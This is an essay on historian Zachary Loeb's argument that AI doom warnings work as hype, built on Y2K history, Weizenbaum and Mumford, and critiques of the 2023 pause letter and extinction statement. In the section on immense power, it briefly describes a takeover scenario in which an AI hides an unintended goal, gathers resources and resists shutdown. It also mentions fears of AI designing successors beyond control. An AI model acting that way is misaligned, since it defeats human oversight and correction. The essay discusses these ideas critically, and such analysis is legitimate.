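# Zachary Loeb on AI Doom Warnings as a Form of Hype

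## Who Zachary Loeb is and which warnings are at issue

Zachary Loeb is a historian of technology at Purdue University who studies predictions that technology will end the world. His work on the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) and on earlier critics of computing contributes to a sceptical argument about apocalyptic talk of artificial intelligence. According to this argument, such talk shares assumptions with utopian promotion, makes AI look more powerful than it is, and draws attention away from harms already under way and the companies behind them. Loeb makes parts of the argument himself, sometimes only as a question, and other critics of the AI industry make the rest.

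His most direct statement is *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026), a May 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. It describes three bleak futures that people tend to imagine, in which AI wipes out humanity, makes surveillance inescapable, or drains life of meaning through layoffs and machine-made content. Loeb finds the preoccupation with these futures understandable, given how often technology executives and financiers bring them up. But he asks whether it might distract people from dangers that look banal and are still serious, such as a technical standard that engineers adopt today and regret in thirty years. He does not say that AI is safe, and he writes that Y2K cannot show whether AI will end the world.

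### Career and writings

Loeb has a bachelor's degree from Ithaca College, a master's in information studies from the University of Texas at Austin and another in media, culture and communication from New York University, according to the University of Minnesota's *Zachary Loeb Named New Tomash Fellow*. In 2016 he began a doctorate in the history and sociology of science at the University of Pennsylvania. His dissertation, *Approaching Midnight* (Loeb 2023), presents Y2K as the point at which Americans had to reckon with how much of daily life depended on computers. He is now an assistant professor, and according to the Social Science Research Council he is finishing a book on the same subject. Purdue University gives the book's working title as *Almost Midnight* and says that it contrasts the media's apocalyptic picture of Y2K with the more measured analysis of computing professionals.

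"I study the end of the world," Loeb told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, when he was a doctoral candidate during the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2024 he was more specific, telling Juana Summers, the host of NPR's *Y2K*, that he is interested in the notion that humanity's "romance with science and technology" is bound to end in disaster. He studies this belief, the people who hold it and what it leads them to do, which is different from forecasting.

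In the Omnia interview, Loeb said that the pandemic was tragic but was not going to be an extinction-level event, and that crises of that kind have always been about people facing the end of the world "as they know it". This distinction runs through his later work. The subtitle of his dissertation plays on the same phrase, and in the 2026 essay he sets aside whether AI will end the world and discusses how it may be reshaping the world as we know it. He gives no probability of human extinction in the essay.

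He also writes for readers outside the university, mainly on a blog called LibrarianShipwreck. *Tech Criticism Before the Techlash*, an episode of technology critic Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us, names Loeb as the blog's author. He was still a doctoral candidate when he recorded it. One of the episode's themes was that the "techlash", the public turn against the big technology companies, is a story that suits Silicon Valley. The idea that criticism can serve the industry it attacks is close to the later charge that doom warnings work as advertising.

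Much of this writing is not about AI. Neither the NPR interview nor the Omnia profile mentions it, and neither does "Apocalypse When", Loeb's December 2025 essay on Y2K. Bunk, a website that collects writing on American history, lists two of his articles from 2024, one about Y2K and one about the CrowdStrike computer outage of that July. The texts that discuss AI are the May 2026 essay and his work on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which includes a journal article and at least one blog post. Only the 2026 essay connects Y2K with the fear that AI will destroy humanity, and its notes cite "Apocalypse When" and an older Y2K essay as groundwork.

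### Mumford and Weizenbaum

Loeb constantly returns to two twentieth-century critics of technology. In *Where We're Going, We'll Still Probably Need Roads*, his review of a book by Marx on transport, he regretted that a work about technology and cities had left out Lewis Mumford, and admitted that he risked becoming a caricature of himself by saying so.

Mumford was an American writer on cities, technology and power. In the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he argued that modern societies had made a religion of technical progress. He used the word "megamachine" for a social order that uses human beings as its parts and wins their consent by giving them a share of the goods it produces. When Summers asked Loeb whether society today could cope with a threat like Y2K, Loeb quoted Mumford, who called himself a pessimist about probabilities and an optimist about possibilities.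 Loeb explained to NPR that people can always mount a sufficient response to a crisis but often fail to.

Weizenbaum worked in the field himself. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, which Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* describes as the first chatbot. The program looked for a keyword in what the user typed, such as "I" or "you", and applied a rule for that word to turn the sentence into a question. If the user typed "I am" followed by anything, it could ask how long the user had been that, without understanding what the words meant. If no rule fitted, it used a phrase like "please go on". Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing. When his secretary tried the program, she asked him to leave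 the room.

Her reaction and others like it alarmed him. He wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His book of that year, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the book "moralistic and incoherent". He replied that using a program as a therapist would be moral if it could cure patients.

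These two arguments have aged differently. The first, that people see far more in a program than its workings justify, was plainly right about ELIZA but does not transfer easily to present systems. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who counts Weizenbaum as an influence, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing modern chatbots to ELIZA is like comparing a 747 to the Wright brothers' plane. The second argument never depended on computers being weak. Even if a machine can do the work of a judge or a therapist, people still have to decide whether it should, and that question becomes more pressing as the machine improves.

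Loeb's journal article on Weizenbaum draws on the letters Weizenbaum sent to Mumford from the early 1970s into the 1980s. Loeb argues that Weizenbaum belonged to a wider community of social critics, many of them Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany, as he was. Writers on computing often treat him instead as a lone prophet, an insider who turned on his own field. There is good evidence that other critics influenced his thinking. In his book, Weizenbaum names Mumford, Hannah Arendt, Jacques Ellul and others as forerunners, and thanks Mumford for reading the whole manuscript. When McCarthy complained that Weizenbaum had picked up his prose style from Mumford, Weizenbaum was delighted. But only Weizenbaum's side of the correspondence survives, and his letters grew steadily gloomier. Loeb acknowledges that Weizenbaum felt alone with his ideas even though others shared them.

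Loeb is an awkward person to cite against doomsayers, because he admires two men whose opponents saw them as doomsayers. The historian Melvin Kranzberg called Mumford "a prophet of doom", and in 1965 Weizenbaum predicted that computer specialists would one day publish their own bulletin, with a clock at five minutes to midnight like the atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock. Loeb can hardly object to dark warnings as such, so the difference lies in the kind of warning. Mumford and Weizenbaum warned about choices and the people making them. Mumford compared himself to the prophet Jonah, who tells people that things will get worse unless they change their behaviour. Weizenbaum called the myth of technological inevitability a tranquilizer of the conscience, because people who believe in it stop feeling responsible.

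The blog post shows what Loeb took from this. Its title is "Computers enable fantasies", and it had appeared by the end of January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before either of the well-known warnings of that year. Roughly Daily's *On the one hand the computer makes it possible in principle* (2023) reprints its ending, in which Loeb repeats five questions that Weizenbaum had put in 1978:

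- who benefits from technological progress, and who are its victims;
- what limits the public and scientists ought to set on computing;
- what the computer does to human dignity and to people's image of themselves;
- what irreversible forces the worship of high technology sets in motion;
- whether our children will be able to live with the world we are building.

Loeb comments that people almost never asked these questions in 1978 and almost never ask them in 2023. The last two questions are about a future as distant as the one in any extinction warning, but the danger in them comes from what people worship and build rather than from a machine acting on its own.

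### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public documents from 2023 did more than any others to make AI catastrophe a mainstream subject. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued the first in March. The signers of this open letter, the "pause letter" for short, urged AI laboratories to take a six-month break from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The number later grew to more than 30,000, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

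The second document, a single sentence, came out on May 30, 2023. The Algorithmic Bridge's *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters* attributes it to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation. The signers of this "extinction statement" declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals among them. They included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto emeritus professor nicknamed the "godfather of AI".

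Commentators often treat the pause letter and the extinction statement as interchangeable, but they call for different things. The letter calls on particular companies to stop a particular activity for a stated time, which they can agree or refuse to do. The statement calls for the risk of extinction to be made a priority, but it sets no deadline, singles out no company, and doesn't say what giving the risk priority would involve. Altman and Hassabis could sign it and keep training larger models without contradicting it. A critic who suspects that doom warnings require nothing of the industry therefore has an easier target in the statement than in the letter, whose signers wanted the leading laboratories to halt their most valuable work. The statement also names extinction outright, while the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" is loose enough to cover more immediate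 problems as well.

Loeb's 2026 essay mentions neither the letter nor the statement. It addresses the general talk about AI among executives, financiers and politicians, so applying his argument to either document extends it beyond what he wrote. Other critics did call these warnings hype in 2023.

One of Loeb's premises is also open to dispute. He wrote in May 2026 that a focus on these risks seems to dominate discussion of technology. Two months earlier, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had said nearly the opposite when introducing an interview with Nate Soares, who still warns of extinction. It said people had started using AI for work, school and birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. Both remarks are impressions with no measurements behind them. If the Centre's is closer to the truth, doom talk diverts less attention than Loeb supposes.

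### Existential risk and hype

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loeb uses the term more loosely, applying the phrase "obvious existential risks" to all three futures he describes. Extinction qualifies on any definition. Under the stricter definition, total surveillance would qualify if nobody could ever undo it, and layoffs and a flood of machine-made content would qualify only if the damage were both drastic and permanent.

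Hype is talk that makes a technology seem more powerful, certain or imminent than the evidence supports, whether the tone is hopeful or fearful. Loeb has mostly used the word for the hopeful kind. In the transport review, he writes of "grandiose hype" over self-driving cars, after which companies made much smaller plans once they had to deal with real streets. In the Weizenbaum article, written before ChatGPT existed, he cites other scholars to say that hype overstates what AI systems can do and that myths about AI distract from the people doing the work. He does not use the word in the 2026 essay, though he complains there of "hyperbolic headlines" about Y2K. Extending "hype" to frightening claims about AI is fair, but it needs a separate argument.

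Under this definition, whether a warning is hype depends on the evidence for it. A terrifying forecast with good support is not hype, and a forecast that went beyond the evidence in 2023 may look reasonable a few years later, once the systems have improved. The speaker's motive doesn't decide the question, since sincere people exaggerate and people with a financial stake are sometimes right. Nor does the warning's effect on public attention, because an accurate warning can crowd out other concerns and the public can ignore an exaggerated one. Loeb's main historical case, Y2K, shows that a danger can be both real and hyped. Much of the press exaggerated it, and when programmers fixed the problem in time, many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

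## What Loeb takes from the year 2000 computer problem

Loeb's view of AI grows out of his research on Y2K, the risk that computers storing years as two digits would fail or produce false data when 1999 became 2000. In his December 2025 essay "Apocalypse When", he argues that most serious experts saw doomsday talk as a distraction from repair work. He also thinks Y2K taught people a lasting lesson about how much they depended on computer systems they never saw. The 2026 essay applies both ideas to AI.

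### A sum that goes wrong

Loeb uses a person's age to show why storing only the last two digits of each year causes errors when the years fall in different centuries. For someone born in 1950, a computer gets the correct age in 1999, because 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000, it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50 instead of 50.

A clerk would see at once that nobody is −50 years old, but a computer might accept the number and store it, so that errors built up unnoticed in its records. It might also shut down, or carry on as before, since many tasks do not depend on dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* also warned that a repaired system could take in bad data from an unrepaired one.

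Loeb writes that it was next to impossible to predict which of these would happen to a particular system. The outcome depended on what each program did with a date after calculating it, and many organisations had no written account of how their older programs worked. Engineers' guesses were often wrong, so people had to test the systems to find out. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K work, gave two examples in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview by the government's Office of International Information Programs. Engineers had assumed that lifts were at risk, but after about a year of testing they found no problem. The chips inside airport runway lights ignored the date, but the control system that switched the lights on and off used it.

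Koskinen said in the same interview that organisations such as the major banks had millions of lines of code to fix, and that the banks worked on the problem for several years.

### Thirty years of two-digit years

Programmers had dropped the century from dates to save money. Computer memory cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as it did around Y2K, according to The New York Review of Books, and NASA's programs recorded the launch of Apollo 11 as 07/16/69. But programmers kept using two-digit years long after memory became cheap. Loeb puts much of this down to technical standards, the shared rules that let computer systems exchange data. He singles out two. FIPS PUB 4, a US federal standard from 1968, set out dates as six digits and allowed a four-digit year where the information covered more than one century. ANSI X3.30-1971, from the American National Standards Institute, also permitted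 two-digit years.

Loeb treats six digits as the rule in both standards and everything else as a qualification. That fits the federal standard but seems wrong for ANSI X3.30. In *What's the Date?* (Honeywell Computer Journal, 1971), the computer scientist Robert Bemer described that standard's two-digit year as an optional shortening of the usual four digits. The institute therefore allowed the two-digit year without requiring it, and thousands of programmers chose the shorter form.

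Loeb calls Bemer's article the first published warning of Y2K. A reader at the time could easily have missed the warning, because it comes in a note on the last page and the article is mainly about why the journal put the year before the month and day. In the note, Bemer advised "extreme caution" in using shortened years for machine processing, but he did not mention the year 2000 or explain what might go wrong. He was clearer in 1979, when he wrote in a computer magazine that a program might "fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

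Federal rules for writing dates changed very slowly. The National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988) made four-digit years the norm but still let users leave out the first two digits where the century was implied. The agency, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), replaced that version with *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998), which took effect on November 15, 1998 and was meant to smooth the change to 2000.

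Managers had little reason to fix the problem early. One who paid to store four-digit years in 1975 would have borne the whole cost, and the benefit would have gone to whoever ran the system 25 years later. Loeb told NPR that in the 1990s people suddenly realised they were the ones who had to fix it.

### The repair, and how much of the outcome was luck

Loeb says many people in computing became aware of the year 2000 problem in 1993, when they read a trade-press article called "Doomsday 2000". Congress held its first hearing on the problem on April 16, 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service.

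Programmers could repair a system by expanding every year to four digits, or by keeping two digits and adding a rule for reading them, a technique called windowing. With a dividing line at 30, for example, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, so it correctly calculates that someone born in "50" is 50 years old in "00". Windowing was quicker but less thorough. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that speakers at the last House hearing on Y2K described it as something like a patch. Two systems with different dividing lines could also misread each other's dates.

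The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The report lists hundreds of faults after the date change, most of which the affected organisations corrected quickly. Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, emergency telephone lines had trouble in several places, and a spy satellite system worked less well. The true number of faults was probably higher, because companies and governments had no reason to report them. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

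Koskinen was sure the work had prevented something much worse. He said in the Office of International Information Programs interview that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". The New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on January 3, he said, and banks and payroll offices could not have done basic sums. Los Angeles County had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 percent would have stopped.

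He admitted that "we got lucky" on another part of the problem. Engineers had worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and switches, because nobody knew how many of them depended on the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested 0.001 percent. Koskinen put the number of chips at 30 to 50 billion, so the earlier estimate implied at least 600 million failures and the later one at most 500,000. The experts, who were not the people selling survival kits, had overestimated the failure rate at least two thousandfold.

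Italy poses a harder problem for Koskinen's account, because it seemed far behind on repairs yet had little trouble. When the House subcommittee asked about such cases, he replied that many countries had done more than they reported, and that outside the most computerised nations people relied on ready-made software rather than old custom-built systems. The Senate committee added that latecomers had learned from those who started early, and that many had temporarily set their clocks back. These explanations are plausible, but Koskinen and the committee were judging an effort they had led or promoted. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* criticises the committee for avoiding any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent, and says no other body had looked into it since.

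The case for the repairs is still good for banks, payrolls and large government systems, because programmers found the faults in the code and could see what those faults would do. The case is much weaker for embedded chips, and nobody knows how much cheaper a later, more selective effort would have been.

### Were the doomsayers a distraction?

Loeb has good evidence that people working on Y2K disliked apocalyptic talk. He told NPR that officials worried about the gloomy press coverage and kept saying that there was work to do, that people were doing it, and that nobody should panic. By the start of 1999, he said, experts and officials expected minor problems at worst. The public instead remembered the planes that fell from the sky in a Halloween episode of *The Simpsons*. Koskinen also struggled for a year and a half to convince people that the repairs were progressing.

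But experts and doomsayers overlapped. Koskinen said that many doomsayers were programmers, who "looked like they should know". They had reason to be pessimistic, since large computing projects usually ran late, cost too much and worked badly. Koskinen disagreed with them about whether people could fix the problem in time, but not about what would happen if the faults stayed in place. His own phrase about the end of the world as we knew it was as dark as most headlines.

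Alarm also seems to have done some good. Bemer's restrained warnings in 1971 and 1979 had little visible effect, while a 1993 article with "Doomsday" in its title prompted the profession to act. This does not prove that frightening language works better, since the closer deadline could also explain the difference. But Koskinen, who would have preferred less hype, thought that publicity probably helped by making more people concentrate on the problem in the last six to nine months.

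Loeb told NPR that computing professionals sometimes used apocalyptic terms in the 1990s, but clearly believed they could fix the problem if they acted. He also admires groups that took the danger seriously without buying shotguns, and prepared by stocking food banks and getting to know their neighbours. His objection to doom warnings therefore applies best to fatalism and to predictions made for entertainment or profit, and much less to warnings that tell people what they can do.

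### Dependence on unseen systems

Loeb's second conclusion has firmer support. Before Y2K, many executives thought of computers as a matter for technicians. The repairs forced them to find out what they owned, and according to the Senate committee, many firms and public agencies discovered that their lists of computer equipment were wrong or did not exist. They also learned how much they relied on one another, as telephone companies began checking whether power companies were ready and banks began checking on telephone companies. Even people who never used a computer depended on all of these companies' systems.

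Loeb's favourite document on this point is Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Bill Clinton signed on May 22, 1998. It concerns critical infrastructure, the systems daily life depends on, such as power, water, banking and telecommunications. In the directive's text, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (White House, 1998), Clinton described these systems as "increasingly automated and interlinked" and said the advances behind this had created "new vulnerabilities". Loeb values the directive because it treats the spread of computers as a source of danger, when most people were celebrating it.

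PDD-63 never mentions the Y2K fault. It refers to the year 2000 only as a deadline for getting protection under way, and it deals mainly with deliberate attacks by foreign states, groups or individuals. Loeb connects it to Y2K through a presidential commission, whose 1997 report had given Y2K as one well-known example of the risks of depending on computers. Officials therefore had other reasons to worry about this dependence, but Y2K was the one that made thousands of organisations examine their own.

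### How far the comparison with AI goes

Y2K had a fixed date, a known fault and a known repair, although programmers might not know where all the two-digit years were. Organisations could also rehearse the date change, as the US Navy did during operations at sea in 1999. AI risk has no agreed date, and researchers disagree about what would cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. They cannot set a clock forward to see what a future system will do. Some also fear systems that would resist correction, a problem Y2K programmers did not face.

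These differences make Y2K a poor source of reassurance about AI. Experts in 1999 could say the problem was real but fixable because they knew the fix and had seen it work. Many countries could start late and deal with faults as they appeared, since most were small and reversible. A danger that could kill everyone before anyone could correct the mistake would allow neither a tested fix nor a late start. However, people who doubted Y2K could look at the faulty code, and nobody can offer such direct proof that AI will cause human extinction.

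Y2K also partly supports people who issue doom warnings. Loeb told NPR that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember it as a joke. This was already happening at the House hearing of January 2000, where Representative Constance Morella asked how a winter storm had caused more damage and inconvenience than Y2K. If AI companies and governments prevented a disaster, the public might laugh at the warnings in the same way. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so a quiet outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right. With Y2K, the claim is believable because programmers had found real faults beforehand. People who warn about AI need similar evidence about AI itself.

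The columnist Peggy Noonan uses the comparison for the opposite purpose in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, written shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. She takes seriously Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI might take over civilisation or eliminate it, distrusts the people building it, and urges readers to concentrate as if this were "Y2K, only real". This repeats a mistake Loeb has spent years correcting, since Y2K was real, and Noonan herself grants that the remedies may have prevented disaster. Her column also contains a better idea, credited to an acquaintance, that the century has been a "reverse Y2K". On this view, computers did their damage slowly after 2000, partly through social media, and few people took countermeasures because the feared night had passed so quietly. This is close to Loeb's worry about dangers that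 look too ordinary to notice.

Y2K is a good guide to how such dangers develop. People adopted a sensible way to save space, wrote it into standards and built on it for decades, until removing it cost $100 billion in one country alone. AI could create dependence in the same way whether or not it ever threatens human survival. Loeb accepts that Y2K cannot settle that larger question, but he goes slightly beyond this when he advises readers, in the same essay, to watch how AI enters daily procedures "instead of focusing on End of Days scenarios". By 1999 the experts had grounds for those priorities, because they had tested their systems and seen the repairs work. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI, so Y2K is a reason to study ordinary dependence in addition to extinction, but not in place of it.

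## Whether doom warnings and utopian promises share the same assumptions

For the claim that AI might wipe out humanity, the public depends largely on people who build AI or used to, and the same industry also promises an age of abundance. Several critics conclude that the warning and the promise are two versions of one claim. Their argument has four steps:

1. Promoters and doom warners both treat AI as immensely powerful.
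2. Both treat its arrival as near or inevitable.
3. Both make its builders the people who matter most.
4. A doom warning therefore also advertises the product.

Loeb comes close to some of these steps when he writes about social media, but he never sets them out together, and he does not take the last one when he writes about AI.

The usual word for what the critics object to is "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." People who produce it accept a company's claims about its product, draw frightening conclusions from them, and pass the claims on to readers who would have distrusted them in an advertisement. Vice, introducing a podcast interview with Vinsel, also applied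 the word to social media and genetics, and admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of the genre. People can produce criti-hype sincerely and earn nothing from it, so calling a warning criti-hype is a milder charge than calling it advertising.

### Immense power

West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) describes the quarrel between AI optimists and doomsters as sectarian. On this account, the optimists really believe in the speed and size of the coming change, and it hardly matters whether the change is wonderful or catastrophic "as long as it's big and soon".

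The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the pause letter more specifically in Normal Tech's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. The signers had written that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence. Much of the excitement about GPT-4 came from its scores on professional exams for lawyers and doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a program will be in the real world. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, but a language model that passes may not be able to. They called the letter criti-hype and said it helped the companies by making them look like "creators of otherworldly tools".

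In Jacobin, Seymour objects on more philosophical grounds to the standard extinction scenario, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that scenario, a system picks up an unintended goal during training, such as avoiding being switched off. It then has a reason to hide the goal, gather resources and resist correction until it can act openly. Seymour answers that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. When researchers talk about its goals, they are describing a regularity in its output, and he thinks the scenario depends on tacitly treating that description as a real cause.

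Loeb is right that the word "goal" can imply more than the evidence supports. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any inner life, and a program that regularly resisted being switched off would be a problem whether or not it wanted anything. People can test for that behaviour without deciding what counts as a goal.

Loeb at most implies that doom warners overrate AI. He remarks in the 2026 essay that technology executives and financiers often discuss disaster, which puts promoters and warners in the same group, but he does not say they are wrong about the technology. He worries about AI in banking, telecommunications, and oil and gas. Software can do damage there without being highly capable, so his concern still applies even if AI turns out to be much weaker, or much stronger, than its makers say.

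### Near, or unavoidable

Loeb is clearer about inevitability in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, his review of the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. He begins with Weizenbaum's attack on the myth that technological change is inevitable and quotes Weizenbaum's retort, "But, in fact, there are actors!" The point extends naturally to AI doom warnings, but the review is about social media.

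Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, takes that step. The Social Science Research Council published Thelot's essay three months before Loeb's. It compares talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end times, and finds the same six stages in both:

- a corrupt or disappointing present, which in the AI version means imperfect bodies and minds;
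- a prophecy, here that superintelligence is coming;
- a time of trials, as people lose their jobs and society comes apart;
- a crisis in which humanity may not survive, because the system does not share human values;
- a rescue, by researchers who work out how to make it share them;
- a paradise of abundance, other planets and life outside the body.

Thelot writes that in both traditions the catastrophe is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise".

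But Thelot gets this sequence by combining predictions of paradise, mostly from optimists, with predictions of catastrophe, mostly from doomers who disagree with them. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone does not regard it as a difficult path to paradise. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic warners, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the catastrophe conditional on someone building superintelligence.

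The charge of inevitability also fits the pause letter poorly. Asking laboratories to stop makes sense only if they can, and the signers pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticised the letter, sound more fatalistic than the signers about containment. They argued that containing language models was a "non-starter" because the models were cheap, the know-how had already spread, and a 4-gigabyte model could run on a 2020 laptop.

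The charge is much stronger against people who warn about AI while continuing to build it. Seymour describes them as reasoning that if conscientious people do not develop AI, worse people will. He notes that fear of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Here the belief that someone will build the technology anyway relieves the builders of responsibility for building it, as Weizenbaum said such beliefs do.

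Many people who warn of AI doom do assume that AI powerful enough to cause it is near. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for the British magazine Prospect, Philip Ball quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

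### The builders as rescuers

In his review of *The Social Dilemma*, Loeb comes close to stating the premise that the people who build a technology are important. He says, in a passage quoted by Read Write Respond, that the film has succeeded if viewers leave it worried but trusting that "Silicon Valley insiders are on the case". Former insiders describe the damage, and their inside knowledge then makes them look like the right people to repair it.

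Ball and Thelot say much the same about AI. Thelot casts the alignment researcher, who tries to make AI systems do what people intend, as the divine figure in a religious story. Ball says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. He complains that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they worked in the industry, and hardly asked where their claims came from.

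Yet Loeb does not dismiss insiders as such. In June 2018 he wrote on LibrarianShipwreck about technology workers who were protesting against their employers' projects. Manojlovic (2018) quotes several passages in *Challenging the Tech Companies from Within*, a message to the nettime mailing list. In one, Loeb asks who bears responsibility for technologies with "clear dystopian potential". In another, he says the protesters' message is "we care", which chief executives would have found hard to say convincingly at the time. He ends his 2026 essay by suggesting that even people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on the choices of those who build it. So Loeb thinks the builders matter a great deal as people who must answer for what they make, though he distrusts them as rescuers.

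Recent warnings from inside the industry fall on both sides of that line. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which gives readers little reason to trust them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that employees of rival AI companies had jointly asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI. They worried most about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Their request involves governments, so it does not leave the rescue to the laboratories. But their employers could easily accept it, because it did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, said they did not want a pause.

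### The warning as an advertisement

Seymour argues that when insiders say their product could end humanity, they are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* explains how such warnings might work as a sales pitch by adapting an older argument about advertising. An advertiser would want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything, so alarm about such a machine helps the company selling it. In the same way, a machine that might become superintelligent appeals to investors and future employees.

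This step is only associated with Loeb. He says that executives and financiers talk about these disasters, never that the talk sells AI.

It also needs more support than the other three steps provide. Customers must want the power despite the danger. That is easy to believe of an investor or an army, but harder of a hospital choosing software for patient records. Warnings can also bring regulation and public hostility. A caption in Jacobin says that the talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business", but this does not show that it helped, because the products were improving at the same time.

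Narayanan and Kapoor identify a more concrete benefit, which is that fear of misuse gave OpenAI a respectable reason to keep useful information from its competitors. The company released GPT-4 with very little information about how it worked, and one reason it gave was the danger of malicious disinformation.

### The question about "nonhuman minds"

The signers of the pause letter asked: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?"

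Anyone who puts the question this way assumes that AI programs could be minds, and that companies may be able to make them cleverer than people. Enthusiastic investors in OpenAI would agree with the second assumption. The wording also describes the minds as replacing people, which leaves out the employers who would dismiss workers and the companies that would sell the AI. The signers were cautious about timing, writing only that this "might eventually" happen. They treated the matter as a choice by asking "Should we", although "we" groups a handful of companies with everybody else. They also shared the promoters' hopes, writing that humanity could enjoy a long "AI summer" and "reap the rewards".

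One might reword the question to leave out minds and include the companies again: should a few companies build software that may eventually do most work better than people, if they do not know how to keep it under control? Someone who fears extinction could accept this version without giving up anything important.

If we also drop the assumption that the software will be very powerful, we are left with questions such as whether companies should be free to replace people with software, regardless of how well it does the job. This is a good question, and close to the ones Loeb borrowed from Weizenbaum about who benefits and who suffers, but it is no longer about extinction. That danger depends entirely on how capable the software could become, not on whether we call it a mind. Pointing out that OpenAI also expects very capable software does not help anyone decide whether to expect it.

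### Why the shared assumption may still be true

Opponents often agree on a claim because it is true. For example, generals who wanted atomic bombs and physicists who wanted to ban them agreed that one bomb could destroy a city.

A speaker's motives also don't settle whether a warning is true. Firms that sold Y2K repairs profited from the alarm, but the faulty dates were still in the code. Motives matter more when listeners have only the speaker's word. A newspaper reader can't check Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, so Ball is right to want to know where it comes from. But he goes too far when he says that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. The probability could still be 10 percent even if the industry framed the risk in a thoroughly self-serving way.

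Thelot makes a similar mistake about religion, concluding from the resemblance to older prophecies that AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The essay mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which someone expected the world to end. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also finds a common pattern in technological doom predictions, and remarks that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds supply. But it argues that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the pattern, which is a better rule. One of Thelot's own examples of a last-minute rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid, and the story's resemblance to the Book of Revelation wouldn't make the asteroid any less real. The list of failed dates is a good reason to distrust people who name the year, but any such list of extinction dates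 would contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

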